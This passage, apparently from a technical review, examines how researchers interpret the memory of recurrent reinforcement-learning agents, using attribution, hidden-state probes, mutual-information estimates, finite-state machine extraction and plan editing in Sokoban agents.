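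To test whether old images influenced the networks, Wang and colleagues altered recorded trajectories but kept everything after the alteration the same, so any change in the final Q-values had to come through memory. In one test, they added noise to a single past image. In another, they shuffled the first few images. Because the shuffled images were all normal game images, the second test also ruled out the possibility that the Q-values changed only because the image-processing layers failed on an unfamiliar picture.

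For these tests they subtracted the average Q-value at each step, which removes any change shared by all the actions. They also recorded whether the best action changed. This comes closer to explaining a choice than the recall density does, because the recall density adds up the derivatives of separate Q-values. Both the noise and the shuffling changed the relative Q-values. In CartPole, a corrupted image could change an LRU network's chosen action 50 or even 100 steps later. The influence lasted this long although the same kind of network performed very well on the easy version of the game, with an average return of 0.99.

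Noisy and shuffled images are unlike the network's normal inputs, so the size of these effects may not match the influence of old images in ordinary play. Still, the effects show that the network depends on old images and that altering those images can reverse its decision. Similar interference could explain why some of Lafuente-Mercado's agents did better without their older observations, although those agents used different kinds of memory and training.

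If an LSTM trained as a DRQN spreads value across past observations in the same way, tracing its choice at a T-Maze junction could credit dozens of identical corridor observations as well as the sign. This attribution might accurately reflect a network whose Q-values depend on far more of the past than the task requires, but it could be hard to pick out the sign, which is the only observation that should decide the turn.

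## What can be read from the hidden state

Attribution traces an output back to the inputs. Researchers can also examine the hidden state directly to see what it contains at a given moment, such as the sign in a T-Maze. They have studied single units, patterns across a whole layer, and the information that a separate model can extract. Only some of this work concerns recurrent Q-networks.

### Single units

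Hausknecht and Stone published the images that most activated each of three LSTM units, out of 512, in their Pong network. Each image superimposes the last ten frames, with the most recent ones brightest. One unit peaked when the agent missed the ball, another when the ball bounced off a paddle, and the third when it bounced off a wall. A unit that truly detects a bounce must combine information from several frames.

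The unit that peaks around a bounce may be responding to any ball close to a wall. Its image would show the same trail in either case, because the trail is drawn from the last ten frames whether or not the unit used them. To check this, we would need to know how the unit behaves when a ball is near the wall without bouncing, and whether it ever fails to peak at a bounce. The images also don't cover the other 509 units or show how these three affect the Q-values.

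An example in *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) shows how easy it is to misread a single unit. The tool displays an agent's memory as a heat-map, with one row per unit and one column per time step. It was tested on an agent with 128 GRU units, trained with an actor-critic method rather than Q-learning, that had to collect four items in a 3D game in a fixed order, beginning with a green armour and then a red one. An expert found a unit that was negative until the green armour came into view and positive afterwards, and concluded that it recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour. In another episode, the unit started near zero. The expert noticed that this episode began with no armour in view, while the first had begun with the red armour in view. The expert then decided that the unit recorded whether the agent had seen any armour, and also whether it had collected the green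 one.

The second reading fits more episodes, but a third could fit even more. Jaunet and colleagues say that their tool can't confirm or refute such readings and only helps users form hypotheses to test elsewhere. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar tool for LSTM policies that control robots. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents one that ranks the memory cells of Atari agents by several metrics. It also lets users run at least simple tests of a hypothesis by altering the inputs and seeing how the agent responds.

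### Looking for a clock

A network may also spread what it remembers over many units. In *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues (2025) looked for a clock in the 256 LSTM units of agents that cook soup in a small grid world. They trained the agents with recurrent PPO rather than Q-learning. The agent puts an onion in an oven and can take out the soup only after a fixed number of steps (7, 8, 9 or 10, depending on the experiment), but nothing shows when the soup is ready. Some agents also had to compare numbers for the first four steps of cooking, and on average they first tried the oven significantly later than agents without the extra task.

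To look for the mechanism, Pednekar and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which the hidden state varies most. The main components oscillated and reset after each delivery. In the agents without the extra task, some oscillations matched the cooking time when it was 7 or 10 steps, but the researchers found no clear evidence of a timer. The agent repeats the same actions for every soup, so a unit that responded only to the agent's position in the kitchen would also oscillate.

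The researchers could not find a timer in the LSTM's activity, but removing the layer showed that the agent's timing depended on it. An agent without the LSTM still delivered soup but no longer timed the cooking. After putting the onion in the oven, it tried to take out the soup at every step until it succeeded.

### Measuring the belief in a recurrent Q-network

Lambrechts and colleagues asked a more exact question of networks trained with the DRQN algorithm: how much does the hidden state reveal about the belief? They chose tasks whose rules they knew, so that they could calculate or approximate the correct belief at every step. If the agent has belief b, takes action a and then observes o′, its new belief is

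$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o'\mid s')\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(o'\mid s'')\sum_{s}P(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and O(o′ | s′) is the probability of observing o′ in s′. The sum in the numerator gives the probability of each state after the action, O gives more weight to states where the observation is more likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

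One T-Maze used by Lambrechts and colleagues moves the agent in a random direction with probability 0.3. If the agent is in the first corridor cell and tries to go right, it reaches the second cell with probability 0.775, stays where it is with probability 0.15, and moves back to the sign with probability 0.075. If it then observes Corridor, it can't be at the sign, so the belief becomes a probability of 0.84 for the second cell and 0.16 for the first. A recurrent layer updates its hidden state in a similar way, so they expected it to learn something like the belief.

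They measured the match by mutual information:

$$I(h;b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

The average is over hidden states h and beliefs b that come from the same history. If the hidden state and the belief are independent, the fraction is always 1 and the information is zero. If the hidden state reveals only which of two equally likely signs the agent saw, the information is 1 bit.

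Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a trained network, so the researchers used a neural estimator called MINE. It takes pairs of a hidden state and a belief from the same history, and makes mismatched pairs by shuffling the beliefs. A second network, F, gives each pair a score, and for any F,

$$I(h;b)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\left[F(h,b)\right]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{F(h,b)}\right]\right)$$

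Training adjusts F to maximize the right-hand side. The best possible F would make the two sides equal, but a network can represent only some functions and training may not find the best of them, so the result is a lower bound.

Suppose the hidden state and the belief are each just the sign. Matched pairs always agree, and shuffled pairs agree half the time. If F gives 0 to pairs that agree and −ln 4 to pairs that don't, the bound is −log₂(0.625), or 0.68 bits. With larger penalties for disagreement, the bound approaches the true value of 1 bit without exceeding it. This guarantee holds for exact averages, but an estimate from a finite sample can overshoot.

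### Results in the mazes and on the mountain

Each network had two recurrent layers of 32 units. Lambrechts and colleagues compared the LSTM, the GRU, the simpler minimal gated unit (MGU), and two versions (BRC and nBRC) of a "bistable" cell designed for long-lasting memory. They trained each type four times on each task and measured the information and the return at intervals during training.

In the T-Maze of length 50, the estimated information in the hidden state and the return rose together, with a linear correlation of 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits reached the maximal return. The maximum possible information is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, because an optimal agent visits the maze's 102 non-terminal states equally often and can always identify its current state. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, so the estimator's lower bound was close to the true value. At length 100, the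 maximum is 7.66 bits and the best networks reached about 7.0. Again, no network below 5 bits achieved the maximal return. In the random maze, the best policies had at least 4.5 bits.

The other two tasks have continuous states. In Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach a summit while staying on high ground, but observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. In Varying Mountain Hike, it also doesn't know which of four directions it is facing. The researchers approximated the belief in these tasks with a particle filter, which keeps a set of possible states, moves each according to the agent's action, and gives more weight to those that fit the new reading. In Varying Mountain Hike, the return rose sharply as the information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

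The table gives the correlations between information and return. Rank correlation measures whether one tends to rise with the other, whether or not the relation is linear.

| Task | All cells, linear | All cells, rank | LSTM, linear | LSTM, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Random T-Maze, length 50 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
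| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The LSTM, the cell used in the original DRQN, struggled to reach a high return in all three mazes and was among the worst cells in Varying Mountain Hike. Its hidden state also had less information about the belief in these tasks, so the most readable hidden states in this study mostly came from other cells.

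Some of the correlation comes from how the study measured information. Each network was measured on histories it had produced itself, and the hidden state can't have more information about the belief than those histories make possible. An agent that keeps bumping into the wall beside the sign visits only two states, so even a perfect memory would score only 1 bit, and the agent's return would also be low. However, the information still increased when the researchers measured GRU networks on histories from a fully random policy, which stays the same throughout training. Learning the Q-values therefore does seem to make the hidden state more informative about the belief, at least in a GRU.

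The total number of bits may not show whether the hidden state contains the sign, which the agent needs to choose correctly at the junction. A hidden state that revealed the agent's cell in the 50-step maze but not the sign would have log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits. That is more than the 5 bits that every successful network had, yet the agent would have to guess which way to go. The sign adds only 1 bit. An agent could also play optimally by remembering only the sign, since the observations show when it has reached the junction. The networks probably stored more because they were trained to predict Q-values, which depend on how far the agent is from the junction.

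### Stored information that the task does not need

Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables irrelevant to the task. Each one drifted at random, and the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step. They measured separately how much information the hidden state contained about the relevant and irrelevant parts of the belief.

As GRU networks learned the 50-step T-Maze, their hidden states gained information about the maze and lost information about irrelevant variables. This continued long after the networks had reached the best policy. Training evidently favours information needed to compute the Q-values. But when there were four irrelevant variables, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the maze, so it would have been wrong to treat the best-represented variables as the reasons for the agent's choices.

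The researchers attribute this to the high entropy of the irrelevant variables. Four continuously drifting numbers can therefore carry more information than the sign, which carries at most 1 bit even though the turn depends on it. The irrelevant readings also enter the network at every step, and a recurrent layer retains traces of its inputs unless it learns to suppress them. The BRC networks didn't learn to do so, and their information about the irrelevant variables didn't fall even when there was only one. With four, neither the BRC nor the LSTM came near the best return.

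We cannot reliably identify the observations that produced a belief, even when we can read the belief clearly from the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state in Varying Mountain Hike shows that the agent is probably facing east. The evidence could have been a fall in altitude after a step forward, a rise after a step to the right, or 20 readings that were inconclusive individually but informative together. In the standard T-Maze, we can trace the belief about the treasure to the first observation, but only because we know from the rules of the maze that no other observation shows where the treasure is. In a task with several possible sources, we would have to compute an attribution for the decoded belief, which would face the same difficulties as an attribution for a Q-value.

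### Random labels, untrained networks and other controls

Most studies read the hidden state with a simple probe, usually a linear model trained to predict some variable from it. The probe's accuracy depends on the probe and the data as well as the network, so it needs a baseline for comparison.

The most basic comparison for a probe's accuracy is with always guessing the most common answer. The accuracy can also be compared with the probe's accuracy before the network has received the information. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), pairs of GRU agents each saw their own state, one of three possibilities, only at the first step, and then exchanged messages. A linear probe read an agent's own state from its memory with perfect accuracy at all ten steps. For the other agent's state, accuracy was 0.334 at the first step, which is chance, and 0.999 two steps later,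 after the messages had arrived. The failure at the first step shows that the probe was not producing the right answer by itself. A T-Maze would allow the same check if the sign were a few cells into the corridor, so that the probe could be tested before the agent sees it.

Random labels test whether a probe is so flexible that it could learn to predict almost anything. An agent that always plays the 50-step T-Maze in the same way produces only 102 different hidden states, and a linear probe that receives DRQN's 1,024 numbers could almost certainly fit any division of them into two groups. Testing the probe on new episodes would not reveal this, because they would contain the same 102 states. Instead, we can randomly label each state A or B and train a second probe to predict the labels. If it does as well as the probe for the sign, the first probe's accuracy shows only that the states differ,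 not that the network has organized them by sign. Hewitt and Liang introduced such control tasks in 2019, and *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) applies them to recurrent agents.

Testing a probe on an untrained network shows how much of its success does not come from training. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, studied recurrent agents trained by policy gradients on tasks with a known optimal belief. In a simple gambling task, they could map the hidden states of an untrained recurrent layer onto the correct beliefs with little error. A random layer can keep a redundant record of the history, and a powerful enough probe can compute the beliefs from that record.

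They therefore tested the mapping in both directions. After training, the beliefs still predicted the recurrent layer's hidden states poorly, even in agents whose returns were close to optimal. This suggests that histories with the same belief led to different hidden states, so the memory kept details that the belief leaves out. Training the agents to also predict the next observations and rewards brought a narrow layer after the memory much closer to the belief. Training for prediction therefore made the belief easier to read than recurrence alone did.

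Recurrent units can provide useful memory without being trained. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the units at their random starting values and trained only the layers around them. With PPO, frozen and trained GRUs could both recall a one-bit cue without error after 128 steps. A frozen LRU could do so after 256 steps and a trained one after 512. In Q-networks trained with PQN on 18 settings of memory tasks, the average return was 0.464 with a frozen LRU and 0.458 with a trained one. The frozen GRU achieved 89 per cent of the trained GRU's return.

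Wang and colleagues measured performance and did not probe the hidden states. But a network can't recall a cue that its memory has lost, so a suitable probe should be able to find the cue even in an untrained memory. Finding the sign in a trained Q-network's hidden state would then be weak evidence that the network had learned to store it. Random memories may also help explain value smearing, since they aren't trained to drop old images that the task doesn't need.

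A probe can also miss information that the hidden state contains. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies an LSTM policy that temporarily loses control of a drone and then regains it. A probe trained on uninterrupted flights may do worse after an interruption because the hidden state has lost information or because it stores the same information in a different form. Training a new probe on the interrupted flights helps to distinguish these cases. Similarly, if a probe for the sign works at the start of a corridor but fails near the end, the hidden state may still contain information about the sign.

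Even with good controls, how well an agent performs may not match how much can be read from its hidden state. In Allchin's experiments, GRU agents steer a hidden automaton, a machine that moves among a few states as symbols arrive. The agent chooses about half the symbols and the rest are random. It is rewarded only at the end, if the machine finishes in an accepting state. With direct supervision, a GRU could learn to track the state. But when Allchin trained agents with PPO on 153 new automata, a linear probe's improvement over always guessing the most common state was less than half the maximum possible in 106 cases. A recurrent layer that can represent the relevant state may therefore never learn to do so from reward.

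The opposite happened in a task where the sequence had to end in 1000. The hidden state contained the necessary information, since the probe's accuracy was 0.62 higher than that of guessing the most common state. But the agent controlled the machine badly, and its success rate was only 41 per cent of the best possible.

Allchin tested whether such an agent uses the information a probe reads by editing the hidden states of five networks trained on a similar task. Each edit moved the hidden state along the probe's direction for a different state. In three networks, the action changed as predicted more often than after a random edit of the same size. In the other two, it did not, even though the probe could also read the state from those networks. Interventions on agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban have given stronger support for probe results.

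## What happens when the memory is replaced or changed

Allchin's edits showed that an agent may not use what a probe can read from its memory. To find out what a memory does, researchers have to change it and watch how the agent behaves. Some replace the whole memory with a small machine that a person can fully inspect. Others keep the network and alter part of its hidden state during play.

### Turning a recurrent network into a Moore machine

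In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extract Moore machines from trained recurrent agents. A Moore machine is a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed output, here an action. The current state and the next observation determine the next state, so anyone with the complete transition table can trace an action back through the observations that led to it.

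A hidden state made of continuous numbers almost never takes exactly the same value twice, so the method has to round it. Koul and colleagues run the trained agent and record its hidden state and its image features at every step. They then train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features. An autoencoder compresses its input x into a short code and reconstructs x from that code. Here, each element of the code has to be −1, 0 or 1:

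$$b(x)=D(\mathrm{quantize}(E(x)))$$

The encoder E produces the code, and the decoder D reconstructs the input from it. A code with 64 elements has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but none of the Atari agents used more than 2,621 of them. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block training, so the researchers pass the error signal through this step as if there were no rounding.

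They then insert both autoencoders into the network, one after the image features and the other in the loop that carries the hidden state to the next step. All information the network carries between steps must now pass through the code. If the score drops, they fine-tune the altered network to match the original's action probabilities.

Finally, they run the altered network and record the old hidden-state code, the observation code, the new hidden-state code and the action at each transition. These records fill a table with one row for each hidden-state code and one column for each observation code. A standard algorithm then minimizes the machine by merging states and observations that do not need to be kept separate. The table contains only transitions that occurred in the recorded runs, which matters for Pong.

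### Tests on known machines

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks for which they knew the correct machine. In the Mode Counter tasks, the environment is in one of four modes, and the agent has to choose the action that matches the current mode. In Amnesia, every observation reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count. In Tracker, an observation reveals the mode only when that mode begins, so the agent has to remember it and count the steps until the next one.

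The researchers trained small GRU networks to imitate the best policy, then extracted machines from them using four combinations of code sizes per task. After minimization, eleven of the twelve machines were exactly right, with 4 states for Amnesia and 10 for each of the other two tasks. The twelfth, extracted for Tracker with the smallest codes, had 50 states and was 98 per cent accurate.

They also used the Tomita grammars, seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of zeros and ones. They write that the machines matched the known ones for every grammar except the sixth. Their table also shows a failure on the fifth, where the eight-element code produced a machine with 115 states and 96 per cent accuracy. With 16 elements, the machine had 4 states and made no errors.

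Every machine that failed to match had an accuracy below 100 per cent, so the researchers could have spotted the failures without knowing the right answer. This is good evidence that the method can recover a network's mechanism in small tasks, although these networks learned by imitation rather than from rewards.

### Machines that play Atari

The Atari agents had a memory of 32 GRU units, received one frame at a time and learned with A3C, which is not a form of Q-learning. The table gives results for the minimized machines, with a range where the results differed between code sizes.

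| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1820 | 1040–1430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest Pong machine has 3 states, one per action, and 10 observation symbols. Each symbol leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway have only one observation symbol, so they ignore the screen. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which the researchers say was not obvious from watching the agent.

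In Breakout, the machine scored about half as much as the network. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine never does. Such moments are rare in the recorded runs, so the autoencoders reconstruct them poorly. The machine may describe the network well on the first board, but its predictions of the network's behaviour on the second would be wrong.

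### Decision points and pruning

Minimization makes a machine smaller but not necessarily readable. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that a single state of a minimal machine could cover frames that had nothing in common for a human player. They therefore went back to the unminimized machines, which can have thousands of states, and simplified only the diagrams, for example by drawing a long chain of states without branches as one arrow. The simplified diagrams keep the decision points, the states from which the next state depends on the observation.

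To see what separates two branches at a decision point, they take one observation that leads to each branch and compute integrated gradients, with one observation as the input and the other as the baseline. They call this differential attention. For each element of the observation code that differs between the two, the pixels' scores add up to the difference between the element's values just before rounding, so the scores explain why the machine took one branch instead of the other.

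In the simplified diagram of one Pong machine, only one decision point remained, and the machine reached it once per round. The two observations that led to different branches were almost identical. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in even and odd rounds, and the machine was branching on that difference. Differential attention highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could easily mislead a viewer into thinking that the agent was judging the ball's path.

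Danesh and colleagues then tested whether the branches mattered. Their method, functional pruning, removes the branches at a decision point one at a time, starting with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken a removed branch, it takes the most common one instead. If the score holds up, they leave the branch out, so pruning preserves the machine's score but not its behaviour.

The table shows the number of decision points before pruning in seven Atari games, first for the smaller codes and then for the larger ones. One set of agents learned with A3C and the other with R2D2, the recurrent Q-learning method described earlier, using a GRU instead of an LSTM.

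| Game | A3C: decision points | A3C: score | R2D2: decision points | R2D2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5, 5 | 60 | 3, 2 | 19, 18 |
| Boxing | 0, 0 | 100 | 0, 0 | 100 |
| Breakout | 4, 5 | 404 | 2, 3 | 758, 763 |
| Ms. Pacman | 43, 34 | 3060 | 21, 25 | about 10,000 |
| Pong | 0, 2 | 21 | 0, 0 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 46, 18 | 2580 | 28, 19 | 381,000, 390,000 |
| Space Invaders | 102, 35 | 1820 | 63, 42 | 51,000, 52,000 |

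After pruning, none of these machines had any decision points left, so each played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen. No score fell, and one Ms. Pacman machine gained 20 points. The R2D2 results are the most relevant because they come from recurrent Q-networks. But the machines keep only the chosen actions, not the Q-values, so they can at best explain what the agent did, not why it expected a certain reward.

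Pruning had different effects in three control tasks with random variation. It reduced the CartPole machines from 6 and 7 decision points to 2, and they kept their perfect score of 500. One of the two decision points is easy to understand: the machine switches from pushing the cart left to pushing it right once the pole's velocity is positive. The Acrobot machines also kept 2. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, 184 of 195 decision points remained with the smaller codes and 230 of 249 with the larger ones. Observations clearly matter to that policy, but a machine with 184 decision points is hard to describe.

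### Two readings of Pong

Koul and colleagues concluded that their Pong policy needed no memory, and Danesh and colleagues concluded that theirs needed no observations. The second study's results support both conclusions about the same network, so the disagreement is not simply due to the studies training different kinds of agent. With the smaller codes, the A3C agent's machine has 383 states and no decision points before minimization, and 3 states and 12 observation symbols after it. Both versions score 21. The R2D2 agent shows the same pattern, with 291 states and no decision points before minimization and 3 states and 15 symbols after it.

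Both readings can fit because the game is deterministic. The same actions from the same start always produce the same frames, so if the agent also chooses its actions deterministically, each frame of the run occurs at a fixed time. Suppose a run starts with the frames A, B, C and D, and the agent's actions are up, stay, down and down. We could say that the agent stays still when it sees B, at step 2, or one step after seeing A. The first rule needs no memory, the second needs no observations, and the third describes a temporal pattern. All three are correct for every recorded run.

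In general, let o_t be the frame and a_t the action at step t. As long as no frame in the run comes with two different actions, either at once or k steps later, we can find functions that satisfy

$$a_t=\alpha(t)=f_0(o_t)=f_k(o_{t-k})$$

The function α depends only on the time step, f₀ only on the current frame, and f_k only on the frame from k steps ago. If all the frames are different, there is an f_k that fits the run for every lag k, so we cannot tell from the run how far back the agent looks.

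The way the minimal machine was built also weakens the reading that the agent uses no memory. Koul's three-state Pong machine came from a larger one with 373 states and 372 observation symbols, whose table has 138,756 entries. A run can fill at most one entry per step, so even a thousand different transitions would leave more than 99 per cent of the table blank. The minimization algorithm, which Paull and Unger published in 1959, is designed for machines with missing entries and can fill each blank with whatever lets more states merge. The rule that each symbol leads to the same state from everywhere may therefore result more from how the blanks were filled than from how the agent behaves.

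The Lunar Lander results are weak evidence that the blanks matter. Episodes vary in this game, so a machine can encounter unrecorded combinations. Minimization is supposed to preserve behaviour, but it lowered the score from 180.4 to 165 with the smaller codes and from 204.9 to 147 with the larger ones. It did not change the score of any A3C machine in the seven deterministic games. Chance differences between episodes could account for part of the drop in Lunar Lander.

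The no-observations reading has its own weakness. In a deterministic game, a successful fixed sequence of actions always exists, because anyone can record a good run and replay it. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a recurrent network need not learn such a sequence. Their pruning results do add some evidence in games such as Space Invaders, where the pruned machine followed a different course from the original but scored the same. Pruning tested nothing in Boxing, however, because the machines had no decision points to begin with.

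Pruning also shows only what the network needs to achieve its score. The original Pong network responded to the ball's starting position, so an attribution that credited those pixels would have been faithful. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an even number, so that the temperature determines the route but not how good it is.

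Now suppose that someone explains a recurrent Q-network's move in Pong by a temporal pattern, such as "it moves up because the ball bounced five frames ago". If the evidence comes from repeated runs of a deterministic game, the bounce always precedes the move, but so does every other event in the run. Changing the game or the network's inputs can separate the explanations, because they predict different results:

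| Change | Agent uses only the current frame | Agent counts steps | Agent responds to the bounce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the start by a random number of steps | Adjusts | Moves too early | Adjusts |
| Replace some of its actions with random ones | Adjusts | Falls out of step with the game | Adjusts |
| Clear the hidden state at every step | No effect | Fails | Fails |
| Edit the bounce out of the recorded frames and keep the rest | No effect | No effect | Makes a different move |

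The first two changes rule out a timetable, and the last two distinguish a reaction to the present from a memory of the bounce. Flickering the screen, as in Hausknecht and Stone's test, would not be enough, because an agent that counts steps doesn't need to see the screen. A real network may also mix these strategies, and then each change would have a partial effect.

When Danesh and colleagues tried randomized Atari games, the method no longer produced readable machines. Different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states. They suggest that their rounding may be inadequate, or that the network may store many fixed action patterns and select the one that best matches its current input. If the second explanation is right, there may be no short description of these agents in terms of temporal patterns.

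More recently, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also extracts finite-state machines from recurrent policies, using either an established algorithm for learning automata or a new way of training a network to encode the hidden state. It fits each machine to the observations and actions in sampled runs, and the machine can choose actions with some randomness. The runs come from several related problems rather than one game, so a machine that just follows a timetable should be less likely to fit. But matching the policy's decisions on those runs doesn't guarantee that a machine will match them on other runs.

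### Editing plans in Sokoban

Editing the hidden state does not require a replacement that behaves like the original. The most detailed experiments of this kind use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, so it does not need memory to recover hidden information. Its memory lets it continue a calculation from one step to the next.

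The agents use DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), an architecture with three LSTM layers that update three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. Researchers can therefore look up what the memory contains about a particular square, which they could not do with the 512 units of a DRQN.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes used only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer, and they did far better than probes given the board itself.

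To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the memory:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

Here g is the cell state at square (x, y), and w_k is the probe's weight vector for the answer k, such as "left". Each test level had a short route and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. The edit added the vector for "never" to the cell state along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. It counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successful edits over 200 levels of each kind, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

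| Edited route | Layer 1: probe | Layer 1: random | Layer 2: probe | Layer 2: random | Layer 3: probe | Layer 3: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 94.6 | 33.7 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | 56.2 | 31.5 | 72.7 | 30.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors always did better than random vectors, but the random ones still succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in most conditions. Results for the random vectors also varied widely between vectors. Some successes may therefore come from disrupting the short plan rather than writing a new one. The researchers also repeated the "never" edits at every step, so a single change to the memory might not have been enough.

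The results of another experiment are harder to explain by disruption. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor and makes the puzzle unsolvable. The agent solved none of them when it had to move immediately, but most of them when it first had to wait a few steps. Adding the right direction vectors to the memory let it solve levels without the extra time. At layer 2, vectors for the agent's path worked well, but vectors for the box's path did no better than random ones.

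Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested similar probes on difficult standard levels instead of specially designed ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They made the smallest change to the hidden state that raised the probe's output to a chosen level, then measured how often the agent acted as the edit implied. The "best case" column counts an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. F1 combines precision and recall, with 100 a perfect score.

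| Probe | F1 | Average effect (%) | Best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, yet using it to edit the memory changed the agent's behaviour even less often. A good F1 score is therefore weak evidence that the agent uses the information the probe decodes. Even the box edits were often temporary, because the network usually formed and followed a better plan once the researchers stopped applying a bad one. The researchers suggest that some edits failed because they changed only one square and left the old plan in the rest of the memory.

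The memory can also change when the input stays the same. The box probe became more accurate when the agent was made to wait in front of an unchanged board. The agent also sometimes walked in circles early in a level, and forcing it to wait for six steps eliminated about 75 per cent of these circles. An attribution over past frames would have to divide the credit for a plan among several identical pictures of the board, although further computation produced the difference between an early plan and a later one.

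### How much of the mechanism was recovered

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later studied how the same network builds its plan. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many could be read without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will move right. They labeled 75 of the channels and found no clear pattern in the other 21.

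They called 59 of the channels path channels because together they contain the planned routes. To test this, they erased what a set of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

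Changing the values in the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 82.5 per cent for the earlier probe. Changing the agent-movement channels redirected it in 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. Edits to two small groups of channels that encode the next action worked at least 98.9 per cent of the time, but those channels feed almost directly into the output, so this result reveals little about long-term memory.

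The weights show how the plan forms. Some filters place the first values next to boxes and targets, and others extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this competition, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

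Of these studies, the one by Taufeeque and colleagues comes closest to a known mechanism, the most demanding sense of "traceable". Their account connects the input to the memory and the memory to the action, and its predictions hold when someone changes the network. They still describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered, and they worked mainly on one trained network, though they found its main components in four others.

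The success depended largely on the memory's grid layout, which an ordinary LSTM lacks, so it does not show that recurrence makes a network explainable. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with no recurrent layer, and Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan in such a network that they could edit. The memory mostly describes future moves, so it shows what the agent is about to do more directly than which past frames led to the plan.

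Both groups trained their Sokoban agents with IMPALA, an actor-critic method, rather than Q-learning, and the 2025 study analysed the network from 2024. The networks output action probabilities and one value for the whole situation, so they have no action gap to explain. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a Q-function because the channels help to choose between moves, but note that the channels' values do not reflect the penalty for each step. They also suggest that the network estimates its overall value by counting active squares. If tests confirmed this, it would be a simple explanation of a prediction.

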